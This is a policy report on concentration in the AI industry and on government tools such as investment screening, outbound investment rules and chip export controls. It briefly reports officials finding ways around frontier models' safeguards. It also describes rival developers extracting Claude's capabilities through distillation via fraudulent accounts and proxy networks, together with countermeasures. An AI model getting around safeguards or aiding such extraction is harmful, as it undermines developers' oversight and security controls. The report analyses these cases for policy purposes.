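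It is less certain that the state lacked this capability. Soghoian asks whether the NSA, which employs many mathematicians, already knew of the weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them. There is no public evidence either way. If it did know, private discovery was useful because it led to a public warning that the NSA had not given. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others can too, so secrecy may give defenders only a little time. Breaking up the companies would not have helped, because more organisations would then have held the same dangerous knowledge. The case supports duties to report and secure such discoveries much better than it supports having more developers.

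### Fragility

When many services rely on one supplier, they all fail when it does. Suppose ten hospitals use AI suppliers that are each down on 1 per cent of days. If every hospital has its own supplier and the failures are unrelated, the ten will practically never lose their AI on the same day. If they share one supplier, all ten will lose it together on three or four days a year. Each hospital loses the same number of days in both cases, but when they share a supplier, it can't send urgent patients to a neighbour.

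A backup AI supplier helps only if it does not rely on the same infrastructure as the main one. If two suppliers are each down on 1 per cent of days, and their failures are unrelated, both will be down on the same day about once in 27 years. If both rent from a cloud that is down on 0.5 per cent of days, they will fail together nearly twice a year. Most AI developers share the same few clouds and chip suppliers, so having ten models to choose from can offer less protection than it appears to. Narechania and Sitaraman warn of the same danger further back in the supply chain, where production depends on a single company or location.

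The argument that concentration lets one failure hit many users at once usually assumes that small suppliers are as reliable as large ones. This may be wrong, because large companies can pay for spare capacity, round-the-clock engineers and better security. Suppose a large supplier shared by several hospitals is down on 1 per cent of days, while separate small suppliers would each be down on 3 per cent, always on different days. Using the small suppliers would prevent the hospitals from failing together but triple the number of days each one loses. Whether ten small failures are better than one large one also depends on the service. A city can cope with ten schools losing an AI tutor, even on the same day, but not with all its ambulance dispatchers losing their software at once.

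### Foreign leverage

A government has leverage over foreign users if it can and will give orders to the supplier and the users have no adequate replacement. For example, on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, the United States ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, as AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reported.

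The Commerce Department ordered a block on foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models after officials reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, 2026). Anthropic called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, 2026). Euronews' *Anthropic stoppt Zugang zu Top-KI* (2026) described the cut-off as a wake-up call for Europe. The order showed that a foreign hospital or ministry could lose a frontier model without breaking any rule.

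It is less clear that a government would use this power to force concessions from an ally. The reported motive in June was security, and the cut-off affected American customers too. Repeated orders would drive foreign buyers to alternatives, including Chinese open-weight models, which bring a different dependence. Losing a three-day-old model does little harm if last month's model still works, but the government's leverage grows as users come to rely on abilities that only the newest models have.

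A supplier's government can also influence a service without cutting it off, for example by delaying a release or deciding which findings an ally may see. In the cryptography case, Britain's knowledge depended on what the US government chose to share. Users may not notice such influence, which makes it much harder to measure than a cutoff.

### Reasons to tolerate concentration

A regulator can inspect three developers more thoroughly than thirty. If each developer has an independent 5 per cent chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one is 14 per cent with three developers and 40 per cent with ten. Fewer rivals may also mean less pressure to release a model before testing is complete. A government can also intervene more easily when few companies hold the capability. The June order to a single company took two frontier models offline worldwide. Such an order could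 not have done this if the models' weights had been open.

Two close rivals may race harder than ten unequal ones, however, and the lead changed several times among just three companies in the autumn of 2026. The arithmetic also gives every accident equal weight, though a failure does more harm at a company that serves a third of the world than at one that serves a hundredth. Concentration may even make regulation harder. A regulator can suspend a small developer without much disruption, but not one that thousands of hospitals and banks rely on. A regulator that deals with only a few powerful firms may also come to serve their interests.

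Another defence of large developers is that they can pay for both capability and safety work. Smaller companies could not have built the models that found the weaknesses in cryptography, and a company that is well ahead can delay a release without losing its lead. But a company that can pay for safety work may not do so, especially when it could use the same chips for its next model. Independent researchers with access to a frontier model can also do much of the testing without paying to train it. The defence is therefore a stronger argument for having large companies build frontier models than for keeping all the safety work inside those companies.

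The national-champion argument is that a country needs very large companies to match a foreign rival. The joint statement published by the NSA calls American leadership essential to prosperity and to the security of digital infrastructure. Supporters could add that the United States wastes part of its compute advantage by spreading its chips over many companies, as in the AI Futures Project's scenario. Higher prices at home may matter little by comparison if being first brings a lasting military advantage.

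The AI Now Institute replies that talk of an arms race shields the leading companies from regulation. Opponents of a federal data protection law, of the antitrust bills of 2022 and of an AI accountability bill all used it as one of their main arguments. More recently, it has helped to justify subsidies and other direct support, and made the companies look too strategically important to fail. This history is a good reason to distrust the argument when an incumbent makes it, but it does not show that the rivalry is imaginary or that the argument defeated any of these bills. AI Now also acknowledges that security policy can hurt companies, since Nvidia lost much of its foreign market because of export controls.

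Even a country in a real rivalry does not necessarily need a single national champion. In 2026, American developers improved quickly while trying to overtake each other. A merger would pool their chips but remove the pressure to compete, and one bad research decision would then set back the whole country. Privacy rules or open access to cloud computing would not change the number of chips in the country. A government that rejects such rules on national security grounds should have to explain how they would slow frontier research.

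### Where the arguments conflict

| Argument | Against private concentration | Against foreign concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Market power | Yes, above all in chips and clouds | Yes, if foreign suppliers overcharge domestic users |
| Political power | Yes, but moving control to the state may bring the same danger | Only if the foreign company gains influence at home |
| Capabilities that states lack | Yes, mainly for duties to report and secure them | Yes, because another government may learn of them first |
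| Fragility | Yes, where services share a supplier | Yes, though a foreign supplier can also be a backup |
| Foreign leverage | No | Yes |

The sharpest conflict is over national champions, which protect a country if a foreign supplier cuts it off but give one group of executives more power over domestic prices and politics. If a European government kept its AI companies separate, each might be too small to replace the American supplier.

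Government control over companies causes a second conflict, between governments. A power that protects Americans, such as the power to make developers withdraw unsafe models, also threatens Britain and France. An agreement to share warnings and give notice before cutting off access would reduce this conflict, but only as long as the United States chose to honour it.

A purchase that reduces fragility can also increase foreign leverage. A hospital with one domestic AI supplier becomes less fragile if it adds a foreign one, but it then depends partly on another state. A ban on foreign models would remove both that dependence and the backup. For a service that must not stop, the safest choice may be to use a domestic supplier day to day and keep an open-weight model ready on the hospital's own computers, but the hospital must then pay for chips that are idle most of the time.

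## Can a government stop a foreign investor from buying into an AI company?

The United States, Britain, China and almost every EU country can block a foreign purchase of an AI company or allow it only on conditions. They do this through investment screening, in which an authority asks whether the buyer could use the company to harm national security. Merger control is a separate process in which a competition authority asks whether a deal would leave customers with too little choice, so even a small fund with no other business in the sector can fail screening.

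A majority owner can move an AI company's research abroad or close it down. A minority shareholder can also be a risk. An investor who attends board meetings may learn how the company trains its models, and one with a veto may be able to stop it taking a defence contract. Each country has to decide which combinations of shares and rights require a review.

### The American committee

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, can review any deal that gives a foreign person control of an American business. The federal regulation *§ 800.208 Control* (eCFR) defines control as the power to decide important matters, such as selling the main assets, closing a research site or appointing senior managers. It sets no fixed percentage of shares that amounts to control.

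In the regulations' examples, an investor with 7 per cent of the shares has control if it can also terminate the company's significant contracts, as does one with 9 per cent that can veto the dismissal of senior executives. But an investor with 13 per cent and one of seven board seats does not have control if its only other rights are standard protections for minority shareholders. Even an investor with 20 per cent does not have control if it has signed an irrevocable agreement to stay passive.

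Since 2020, the U.S. Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) has also let CFIUS review some investments that do not give the investor control. It can do so only for "TID" businesses, which work with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Under the test, as reproduced by the legal site FindLaw, CFIUS can review a stake of any size if it gives the investor access to nonpublic technical information, a seat or observer's place on the board, or a say in important decisions beyond voting as a shareholder.

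AI itself is not on the TID list. "Critical technology" mostly means technology subject to export controls. A designer of advanced chips usually qualifies, but a developer of language models qualifies only if some of its technology is subject to those controls or it holds enough sensitive personal data.

Most filings are voluntary, but an investor must file if the company would need an export authorisation to send its critical technology to that investor. An investor must also file if it is buying at least 25 per cent of a TID business and a foreign government owns at least 49 per cent of the investor. eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* sets the deadline at 30 days before the deal closes. Many investors file voluntarily because CFIUS can review a deal after it closes, and clearance largely removes that risk.

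The parties can file a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses within 30 days, or a full notice, which starts a 45-day review. If the committee still has concerns, it can investigate for another 45 days, or 60 in extraordinary circumstances. It can then clear the deal or negotiate a mitigation agreement, a binding contract in which the parties promise, for example, to keep foreign staff away from source code or to appoint a government-approved director.

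If the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) finds that no agreement with the parties would resolve the national security risk, it refers the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide and can prohibit it or order the investor to sell. Courts cannot review the president's findings, although a federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the parties must be able to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. Few deals get that far, because investors who expect a refusal usually withdraw.

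### The British Act

Britain's National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, relies more on fixed thresholds. It lists 17 sensitive areas of the economy, including AI. A buyer investing in a company in one of these areas must notify the government before its share of the company's capital or votes passes 25, 50 or 75 per cent. A deal completed without approval is void, and the buyer risks a fine of up to 5 per cent of its worldwide turnover or £10 million, whichever is greater.

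The government has 30 working days to clear a notified deal or call it in for a full assessment, which takes another 30 working days, often longer. It can also call in deals that nobody had to notify, including purchases of technology and smaller stakes that give the buyer "material influence" over a company's policy. It can generally do so up to five years after a deal closes, but no more than six months after learning of it.

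The call-in of the chip company FTDI took years to resolve. Investors linked to the Chinese state bought 80.2 per cent of it in December 2021, just before the Act came into force. The government called in the deal in November 2023 and a year later ordered the investors to sell. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *UK Investment Screening* (2026) reports that the investors challenged the order in the High Court and lost. The government conditionally approved a new buyer in July 2026.

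The British definition of AI has caused many unnecessary filings. It covers research and products that use AI to identify or track people, objects and events, as well as AI for advanced robotics and cyber security. In March 2026, the government decided to limit the definition to companies that create or modify AI systems (UK Government, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations*, 2026). In most cases, a company that only uses AI, such as a shop running a licensed chatbot, would no longer be covered.

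Some respondents to the consultation wanted a threshold based on computing power, but the UK Government's announced revisions do not include one. A threshold would be easier to apply, though it might miss a small company with a valuable training method. As of September 2026, the new definition still needed legislation. By then, Britain had moved its screening unit from the Cabinet Office to the business department, and the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner found no sign that this would make reviews more lenient.

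### The European regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* requires every member state to screen certain investments before they close. It entered into force on 16 July 2026, but most of it applies only from 17 January 2028. Until then, national screening laws continue under an older EU regulation. Most of the change will be in what countries screen, because 26 of the 27 member states already had a screening law and Cyprus was due to follow in April 2026, according to JD Supra's *Update to the EU FDI Screening Regulation*.

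Compulsory screening covers companies that research or develop either of the following:

- general-purpose AI models, or systems based on them, "suitable for the development of space or defence application";
- general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, or systems based on them.

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk mainly by comparison with the most capable models, and presumes a model poses it if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The list should therefore cover any European developer of a frontier model. It leaves out most narrow tools, such as a program that reads X-rays, unless a member state adds them to its own list. The text does not make clear whether the condition about space and defence applies to the models or only to systems based on them.

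The regulation applies when an investment of any percentage gives a foreign investor "effective participation in the management or control" of the company. Shares, votes, contracts and board seats can all contribute, while purely financial investments are exempt. The regulation also covers purchases through an EU subsidiary that a foreign investor controls, such as a company set up in Luxembourg to avoid screening.

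The country where the AI company is established makes the decision. It has 45 days for a first review, and the regulation sets no common limit for any investigation that follows. If a foreign state controls the investor, the host country must inform the other member states and the European Commission within 15 days of the filing. They can object but cannot veto the decision, and the host country must consider their objections and explain its decision. The host country may prohibit the deal only if milder measures, such as limits on the investor's votes or access to technology, would not be enough.

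This arrangement respects each country's responsibility for its own security, but the country that decides may not be the one most at risk. Suppose a foreign fund wants to invest in a French developer whose models German hospitals rely on. Germany could object, but the decision would be up to France, which would get the capital and the jobs. Germany would bear much of the risk if the fund later interfered with the service.

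### A state fund buys 6 per cent, then 26

Suppose a fund wholly owned by a foreign government wants to buy 6 per cent of an AI developer. The deal would also let the fund send an observer to board meetings, who could listen and read the papers but not vote. Investors from the fund's country have no special exemption.

In the United States, a 6 per cent stake would not give the fund control unless it came with strong vetoes or similar rights. CFIUS could still review the purchase if the developer is a TID business, because the fund would get a board observer seat. In an eCFR example, a 4 per cent stake with an observer seat qualifies. The fund would have to file only if sending it the developer's critical technology would require an export authorisation. If the developer is not a TID business, CFIUS has no power over the deal.

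In Britain, the fund would not have to notify anyone. The government could call in the deal only if the fund gained material influence, which a 6 per cent stake and a silent observer would rarely provide. The result under the EU regulation is less certain. The stake might count as effective participation if the fund also had a contract giving it a say in the developer's plans, although an observer without a vote is not the "significant board representation" that the preamble mentions.

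With a 26 per cent stake, the fund would have to file in the United States for any TID business, even if the technology needed no export authorisation. If the other shareholders were small and scattered, the stake might amount to control, and CFIUS could then review it whether or not the developer is a TID business. In Britain, the fund would have to notify the government and wait for clearance. In an EU country, the fund would almost certainly need approval before the purchase if the developer's work is on the common list, and that country would have to tell the other member states.

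| | 6 per cent with an observer | 26 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Reviewable if a TID business; filing compulsory only for some critical technology | Filing compulsory if a TID business |
| Britain | No compulsory filing; call-in possible but unlikely | Filing compulsory if the AI work is on the list |
| EU, from January 2028 | Depends on the fund's other rights | Prior approval almost certainly compulsory if the AI work is on the list |

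The American rules are better at catching an investor who wants information rather than votes. The British threshold is easier for companies to apply, but an investor can avoid the compulsory filing by staying just below it, for example by buying 24.9 per cent. The government can still call in such a deal for review.

### What governments have done

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can reverse a minority investment well after the money has arrived. In 2022, Prosperity7, a venture fund linked to the Saudi oil company Aramco, led a $25 million investment round in Rain AI, a Californian start-up that designed AI chips and was backed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Bloomberg reported in November 2023 that CFIUS had made the fund sell its shares, which went to a Silicon Valley investment firm. CFIUS cases are confidential, so the government gave no public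 reasons and outsiders can't judge whether the danger was serious.

Cerebras, another American chip designer, kept its foreign investor by limiting it to non-voting shares. When Cerebras applied to list on the stock market in 2024, its prospectus showed that G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, planned to buy $335 million of its shares. US officials worried about G42's past links to Chinese technology companies, and the CFIUS review delayed the listing. The two companies changed the deal, and Cerebras announced in March 2025 that CFIUS had cleared it.

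But G42 had also provided 87 per cent of Cerebras's revenue in the first half of 2024. A customer that important can influence a company's products and plans without owning any shares, because the company could hardly survive losing it. Removing G42's voting rights did not reduce this dependence, which Cerebras could do only by finding other customers.

Gulf states have also invested in the leading American AI developers. Abu Dhabi's MGX fund has put money into OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI), and Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI. The US government has not publicly blocked any of these investments. Anthropic's managers excluded Saudi buyers when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its stake in the company in 2024. By July 2025, however, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told staff in a memo published by Wired that the company would seek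 money from the Gulf.

A small stake in such a company gives a fund little formal power. But the developers expect to keep raising money, so they have reason to please an investor that might pay for the next data centre. Screening each deal separately can also miss the influence of a fund that owns part of several competitors. The EU regulation at least lets the Commission issue an opinion on two or more investments together, for example because they have the same investor.

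China went further than any of these governments when it ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, for which Meta had paid more than $2 billion. In a one-line announcement on 27 April 2026, China's planning agency prohibited the foreign acquisition and required the parties to withdraw, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) describes the order as probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under review rules that took effect in 2021. The law firm O'Melveny says China had never before used these rules to undo a completed deal.

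Manus was legally a Singaporean company, so China based its claim to jurisdiction on the company's remaining links to China, such as its founders and the origins of its technology, according to The Next Web's *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China’s block*. If other governments accepted this reasoning, founders could not avoid their home country's screening by registering their company elsewhere. China could also put pressure on Manus executives, who faced travel bans, according to KSL's *China orders Meta to unwind $2B purchase of AI startup Manus*.

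Meta prepared to comply, but the purchase of an AI company is hard to undo completely. The buyer can return shares and delete files, but its engineers will still know the methods they learned. Screening before a deal closes therefore protects know-how much better than a later order to sell. The preamble to the EU regulation makes the same argument for requiring approval in advance.

### How often governments intervene

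Parties made 347 filings to CFIUS in 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *CFIUS 2025 annual report*. The committee investigated 55 per cent of the full notices and imposed conditions in 12 per cent of cases. It also examined 90 deals that the parties had not reported to it. Chinese investors submitted the most full notices, 33, but many of these were probably repeat filings. If each deal is counted once, investors from Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada submitted the most.

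The British government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, 15 per cent more than the year before. Of these, 1,135 were compulsory, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner counts far fewer filings in France (417) and Germany (339) in 2025.

The British government cleared 95.6 per cent of the deals it reviewed at the first stage and called in the other 54. It made nine final orders, about one for every 140 deals reviewed. Eight imposed conditions and one blocked a deal. Chinese investors were involved in 30 per cent of the deals called in but only a small fraction of those notified. By September 2026, Britain had blocked eight deals in total since the Act came into force.

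Most American filings are voluntary, so parties tend to notify the deals they are worried about, while the British rules cover many harmless ones. The difference between the American and British figures therefore does not show that American officials are stricter. A low number of blocks is also weak evidence about whether screening works, because some investors withdraw or never make an offer.

Figures for AI alone are scarce. AI was the fifth most common sector among deals the British government called in for review in 2024–25, according to Mondaq's *Developing trends from the latest annual report*. A year later, it was not in the top three for either call-ins or final orders. With so few cases, one or two deals can change the ranking, so these figures cannot show whether AI deals are becoming riskier.

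### What screening misses

The American and European rules apply only to foreign investors. If a large American technology company buys an American laboratory, CFIUS cannot review the deal, even though it leaves one fewer independent developer. British law covers buyers of every nationality, and British investors were involved in 52 per cent of call-ins in 2025–26. But the law lets the government intervene only to protect national security, not because a buyer is becoming too powerful in the market.

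Foreign money can also reach a company through an investment fund with an American manager. Under an exemption in the eCFR, CFIUS generally cannot review a foreign investor's share of such a fund if the investor has no control over the fund's decisions or the choice of its manager and receives no confidential technical information. This is reasonable, since such an investor gains little except a return on its money. The exemption is less reassuring when one state provides much of a fund's capital, because the manager will want that state to invest in the next fund too.

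The American rules generally don't cover loans unless they give the lender rights like those of a shareholder, or the borrower is about to default and hand the company to the lender. A lender can still have great influence over a borrower that needs more time to repay. This influence matters more as developers and data centre companies borrow to build.

Screening also does not cover cloud contracts, even when a developer depends heavily on its cloud provider, because the provider owns no shares in the developer. The preamble to the EU regulation states that suppliers can have leverage over a company, but the regulation applies only when the foreign company also provides capital. If an American cloud company bought 10 per cent of a European developer that rents from it, the host country could consider the cloud contract when judging how much influence the American company had gained.

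In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its key staff, which can achieve much the same as a takeover without any sale of shares. Britain can review some purchases of rights to use technology, but no screening law prevents engineers from resigning and joining a foreign employer. A foreign company can also open its own laboratory and recruit locally. The EU regulation lets member states decide whether to screen these new operations.

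### The cost to start-ups, and the American fast track

Delay harms a small company far more than a large one. Suppose a start-up has $6 million left and spends $2 million a month. If CFIUS takes 90 days to complete a review and an investigation, the start-up will have run out of money by the time it receives approval, even without counting the weeks needed to prepare the filing. In Britain, the government took an average of 11 working days in 2025–26 to accept a compulsory notification as complete, up from seven the year before. The first review can take another 30 working days, so even an ordinary clearance can take about eight weeks.

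A domestic investor who can pay without waiting for a review has an advantage and may demand more shares for the same money. In AI, the richest domestic investors include the large cloud and chip companies, so screening can reduce foreign influence but make start-ups more dependent on the companies that already dominate the industry. Nobody knows how often this happens, because official statistics do not count investments that were never proposed. Screening is easiest to justify when the start-up has technology that would be hard to replace or recover.

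Governments can reduce this burden by screening fewer companies, as Britain plans to do, or by checking regular investors in advance. The US Treasury announced a "Known Investor Program" in May 2025. On 9 February 2026 it requested comments on the details, as Sidley's *U.S. Treasury Publishes Its Proposal for a “Fast Track” CFIUS Known Investor* (2026) explains. Investors would provide detailed information about themselves before they had a particular deal in mind, so that CFIUS could review their deals faster.

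To qualify for the proposed program, an investor would need a history of CFIUS filings, a clean compliance record and few links to adversary countries through its owners, managers, staff or suppliers, according to Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program*. These conditions favour large funds that invest in the United States regularly. A Gulf state fund might qualify if it could show that its links to China were limited enough, while a small Danish fund making its first American investment would not, even if it posed less risk. Start-ups would get faster access to money from large foreign investors but not from new ones.

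An investor from a friendly country can also pose a risk. *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a German company's plan to buy another German company with operations in the United States. CFIUS raised concerns because the buyer was a subsidiary of a Chinese investment firm. Under a fast track, CFIUS would need to repeat such ownership checks, since a fund can take on new partners after it qualifies. It would also still have to examine the terms of each deal, because even a trusted fund's observer could take a developer's training methods abroad.

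## Can a government stop its own money, chips and models from building up a foreign rival?

A country's investors can finance a foreign AI developer, its chip companies can sell that developer hardware, and its AI companies can sell access to models that the developer then copies. None of this involves a takeover, so investment screening does not cover it. The United States tries to restrict all three, mainly to slow China. Its rules on money and chips are detailed, but many of its measures against copying are still proposals.

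### American money in Chinese companies

Outbound investment controls ban a country's investors from investing in foreign technology firms, or require them to notify the government when they do. President Biden ordered the American programme in August 2023, and it took effect on 2 January 2025. In December 2025 Congress gave it a firmer legal basis with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. The Treasury proposed new regulations under the Act on 22 October 2026.

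The US Treasury's proposed rule, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), is open for public comment until 7 December 2026. The Act requires a final rule by 13 March 2027. The old programme stays in force until then, and the new rule would not be retroactive, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

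The Treasury worries that, along with money, American investors bring advice, contacts and a good name, which help a young company find customers and further funding.

According to the National Law Review, the programme in force bars Americans from investing in a Chinese AI developer whose system is meant for military, government intelligence or mass surveillance use, or took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. The limit is 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences. If a system falls outside these bans but took more than 10²³ calculations, or is meant for certain other uses such as cybersecurity or controlling robots, investors only have to notify the Treasury.

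The proposed rule would replace all this with a ban on investing in Chinese developers of any "super intelligence system", the Trump administration's new term for an AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026). The ban would have no computing threshold, and notifying the Treasury would not be enough for any category of AI system. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) says the definition covers agents, robots, self-driving vehicles and drones. Rhodium Group attributes the change to the speed of progress, which makes it hard for any single threshold to identify advanced models.

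| What the Chinese company develops | Programme in force | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| A language model trained with 10²⁶ calculations | Ban | Ban |
| A language model trained with 10²⁴ calculations | Notice | Ban |
| A small translation model trained with 10²² calculations | No restriction | Ban |
| Ordinary chips | Notice | Notice |

Most of the change therefore affects companies well below the frontier. A flat ban is easier to apply because investors no longer have to find out how much computing power a start-up used, but it also stops many harmless investments.

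The proposal would still require only notice for investment in some hardware, including the connections between processors in supercomputers. It would ban investment in companies that make high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large quantities, or certain optical parts for data centres. It would also ban investments that otherwise require only notice if the company or an affiliate were on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies or on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts foreign companies' access to American technology.

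The rule would bind American citizens, permanent residents and companies, as well as anyone in the United States. Besides China, it would cover Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. It would also apply to companies registered elsewhere if they are at least half owned, or controlled, from one of these countries, according to the trade publication Inside BCI's *US Treasury proposes barring new US private investment* (2026). The Treasury had struggled to justify reviewing an investment in the start-up Manus by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, after Manus moved its legal home to Singapore. Rhodium Group thinks the Treasury widened its definitions to avoid the same problem.

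Investors could still legally buy publicly traded shares, provided they got no board seat or similar rights. They could also put up to $2 million into a foreign fund as a passive partner, or more if the fund promised not to use the money for a banned deal. Commitments made before the final rule would remain legal, as would bank lending. *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) describes a general exemption for deals of up to $50,000, but Inside BCI reports that the exemption applies only to deals that require notice. If so, even a $10,000 direct investment in a private Chinese AI developer would be illegal.

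The stock market exception is large. The proposal forbids an American fund from putting $20 million into a private Chinese developer, but once the developer lists in Hong Kong, as MiniMax and Z.ai did in January 2026, the fund can buy $20 million of its traded shares. The exception makes sense if the main danger is the advice and contacts that come with a private investment, but less sense if the danger is the money, because a higher share price lets a company raise more by issuing new shares.

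The Treasury received only about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months. That count does not show how many deals investors dropped, or how often someone else supplied the money instead. European and Gulf investors can do so unless Americans control them. State investment funds and state-owned shareholders also back leading Chinese developers, so American restrictions probably matter most to young companies that Beijing does not yet support. Rhodium Group expects Washington to press its trading partners to adopt similar rules.

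### Chips, and the Megaspeed case

The United States has required a licence to export the most capable AI chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department defines these chips by their performance. Nvidia responded by designing slower chips that stayed just under the limits, which the department tightened a year later.

In 2025 the US government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, then allowed them again within months. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider applications to export chips about as capable as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, on conditions that included independent testing and a cap on volume. It continued to refuse most licences for newer chips such as the B200. Because the controls work through licences, their strictness depends heavily on which applications officials approve.

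Export controls also depend on knowing where the chips go. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, raised concerns about smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet. Customs checks can't detect this kind of use, because a company that rents a chip in Malaysia never imports it.

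The hearing was largely about Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that bought Nvidia chips. Senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the smuggling of chips into China, the sales to Megaspeed and an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. House members had interviewed him privately two days earlier.

Huang denies the main allegations. He says that Megaspeed did not divert chips to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*) and that Nvidia broke no American law (Combs, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang delivers opening statement at first US congressional hearing*). He also denies giving Alice Huang confidential information. The Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee accused him of "willful blindness" (CBS News, 2026, *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness"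 over national security risks*).

The accusations are stronger than the public evidence. On the day of the House interview, EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to Face Congress Over Megaspeed Probe* (2026) concluded that public records did not establish illegal diversion to China. Shipping documents, serial numbers and inspections could establish where the chips are. Investigators would still need the data centres' customer records to find out who was using them, even if every chip had stayed where Megaspeed installed it.

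Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, also asked why the government had let Nvidia's sales go ahead. The question is fair whatever the facts about Megaspeed. Nvidia profits from each sale, yet the controls rely on it to check its customers. A middleman has even less reason to be careful. If a smuggler makes $10,000 on each of 1,000 chips, or $10 million in total, and has a one in ten chance of getting caught, a fine would have to exceed $100 million to make the business unprofitable on average. A shell company with no assets could not pay it.

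### Copying a model through its answers

A developer that wants to distil a rival's model collects a large set of tasks, sends them to the rival's API and stores the answers. It then trains its own model to answer in the same way.

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That is an average of fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. If each exchange cost three cents, the total would have been about $480,000, which is tiny compared with the billions that a leading developer spends on research.

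In November 2026, after a seven-month investigation, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on Chinese AI models. Its third finding is that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models", and that American firms help to supply training data for Chinese ones. The report cites federal investigations that found major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks (services that hide where a request comes from).

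There is good reason to believe that copying took place on a large scale, but how much of China's progress it explains is much less certain. The committees requested documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. These companies can explain why they use Chinese models, but they do not know how the developers trained them. The committees also received classified briefings, which outsiders cannot check. Account logs can show what a Chinese developer took, but not how much worse its model would have been without it.

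One of the committees' own examples fits the finding poorly. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from general release five months earlier, so few outsiders could send it questions and Z.ai would have found it hard to copy directly. Z.ai may have learned from other American models instead, but strong independent research by Chinese developers would also explain the result.

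The committees recommend sharing information about threats, strengthening defences, penalising illicit extraction and working with allies. Sharing information would help when one developer closes a copier's accounts and the copier moves to another developer. Penalties may do less, because Z.ai was already on the Entity List when it released the model that worried the committees. The committees also want an American open-weight alternative to the Chinese models. This might win back customers, but it would give rivals another model to learn from.

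To make copying by distillation harder, developers can check customers' identities, look for unusual patterns of use and hide the reasoning behind an answer. These measures inconvenience honest customers, who may want to see the reasoning to judge whether an answer is right. They will not stop all copying, since distillation sometimes needs few examples. The surest defence is to withhold the model, but then the developer loses the revenue that pays for the next one. The American order of June 2026 withheld Anthropic's newest models from foreign users.

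### What have the controls achieved?

The controls have probably had their largest effect on hardware. Chinese companies own only about 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, despite having the money and electricity for much more. Smuggling is also evidence that the controls limit supply, because few buyers would pay a smuggler for chips they could order from Nvidia. But Beijing may have caused some of the shortage itself, since it has at times discouraged companies from buying American chips.

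The effect on models is harder to see. The best Chinese models trail the American frontier by months rather than years, and the House committees argue that even a safe six-month lead no longer exists in cybersecurity. This short lag is consistent with arguments both for and against the controls. Critics can point out that a huge difference in compute has produced only a small lead. Supporters can answer that China, with its many skilled researchers, might have caught up or moved ahead if it had been able to buy all the chips it wanted.

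The most serious objection is that the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency. A Chinese developer that cannot rely on Nvidia has to buy from Huawei and adapt its software to Huawei's chips, which gives Huawei revenue and practical experience. *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026) reported in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model. This is progress, but serving a model is easier than training one, because an operator can serve customers from many small groups of chips, while a large training run needs thousands of chips to work together for weeks.

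China also wanted its own chip industry before the controls began, so the controls did not create that ambition. And Huawei cannot turn extra orders into chips without manufacturing equipment and memory, which the United States and its allies also restrict. The objection becomes stronger as Chinese companies learn to make the equipment and memory themselves.

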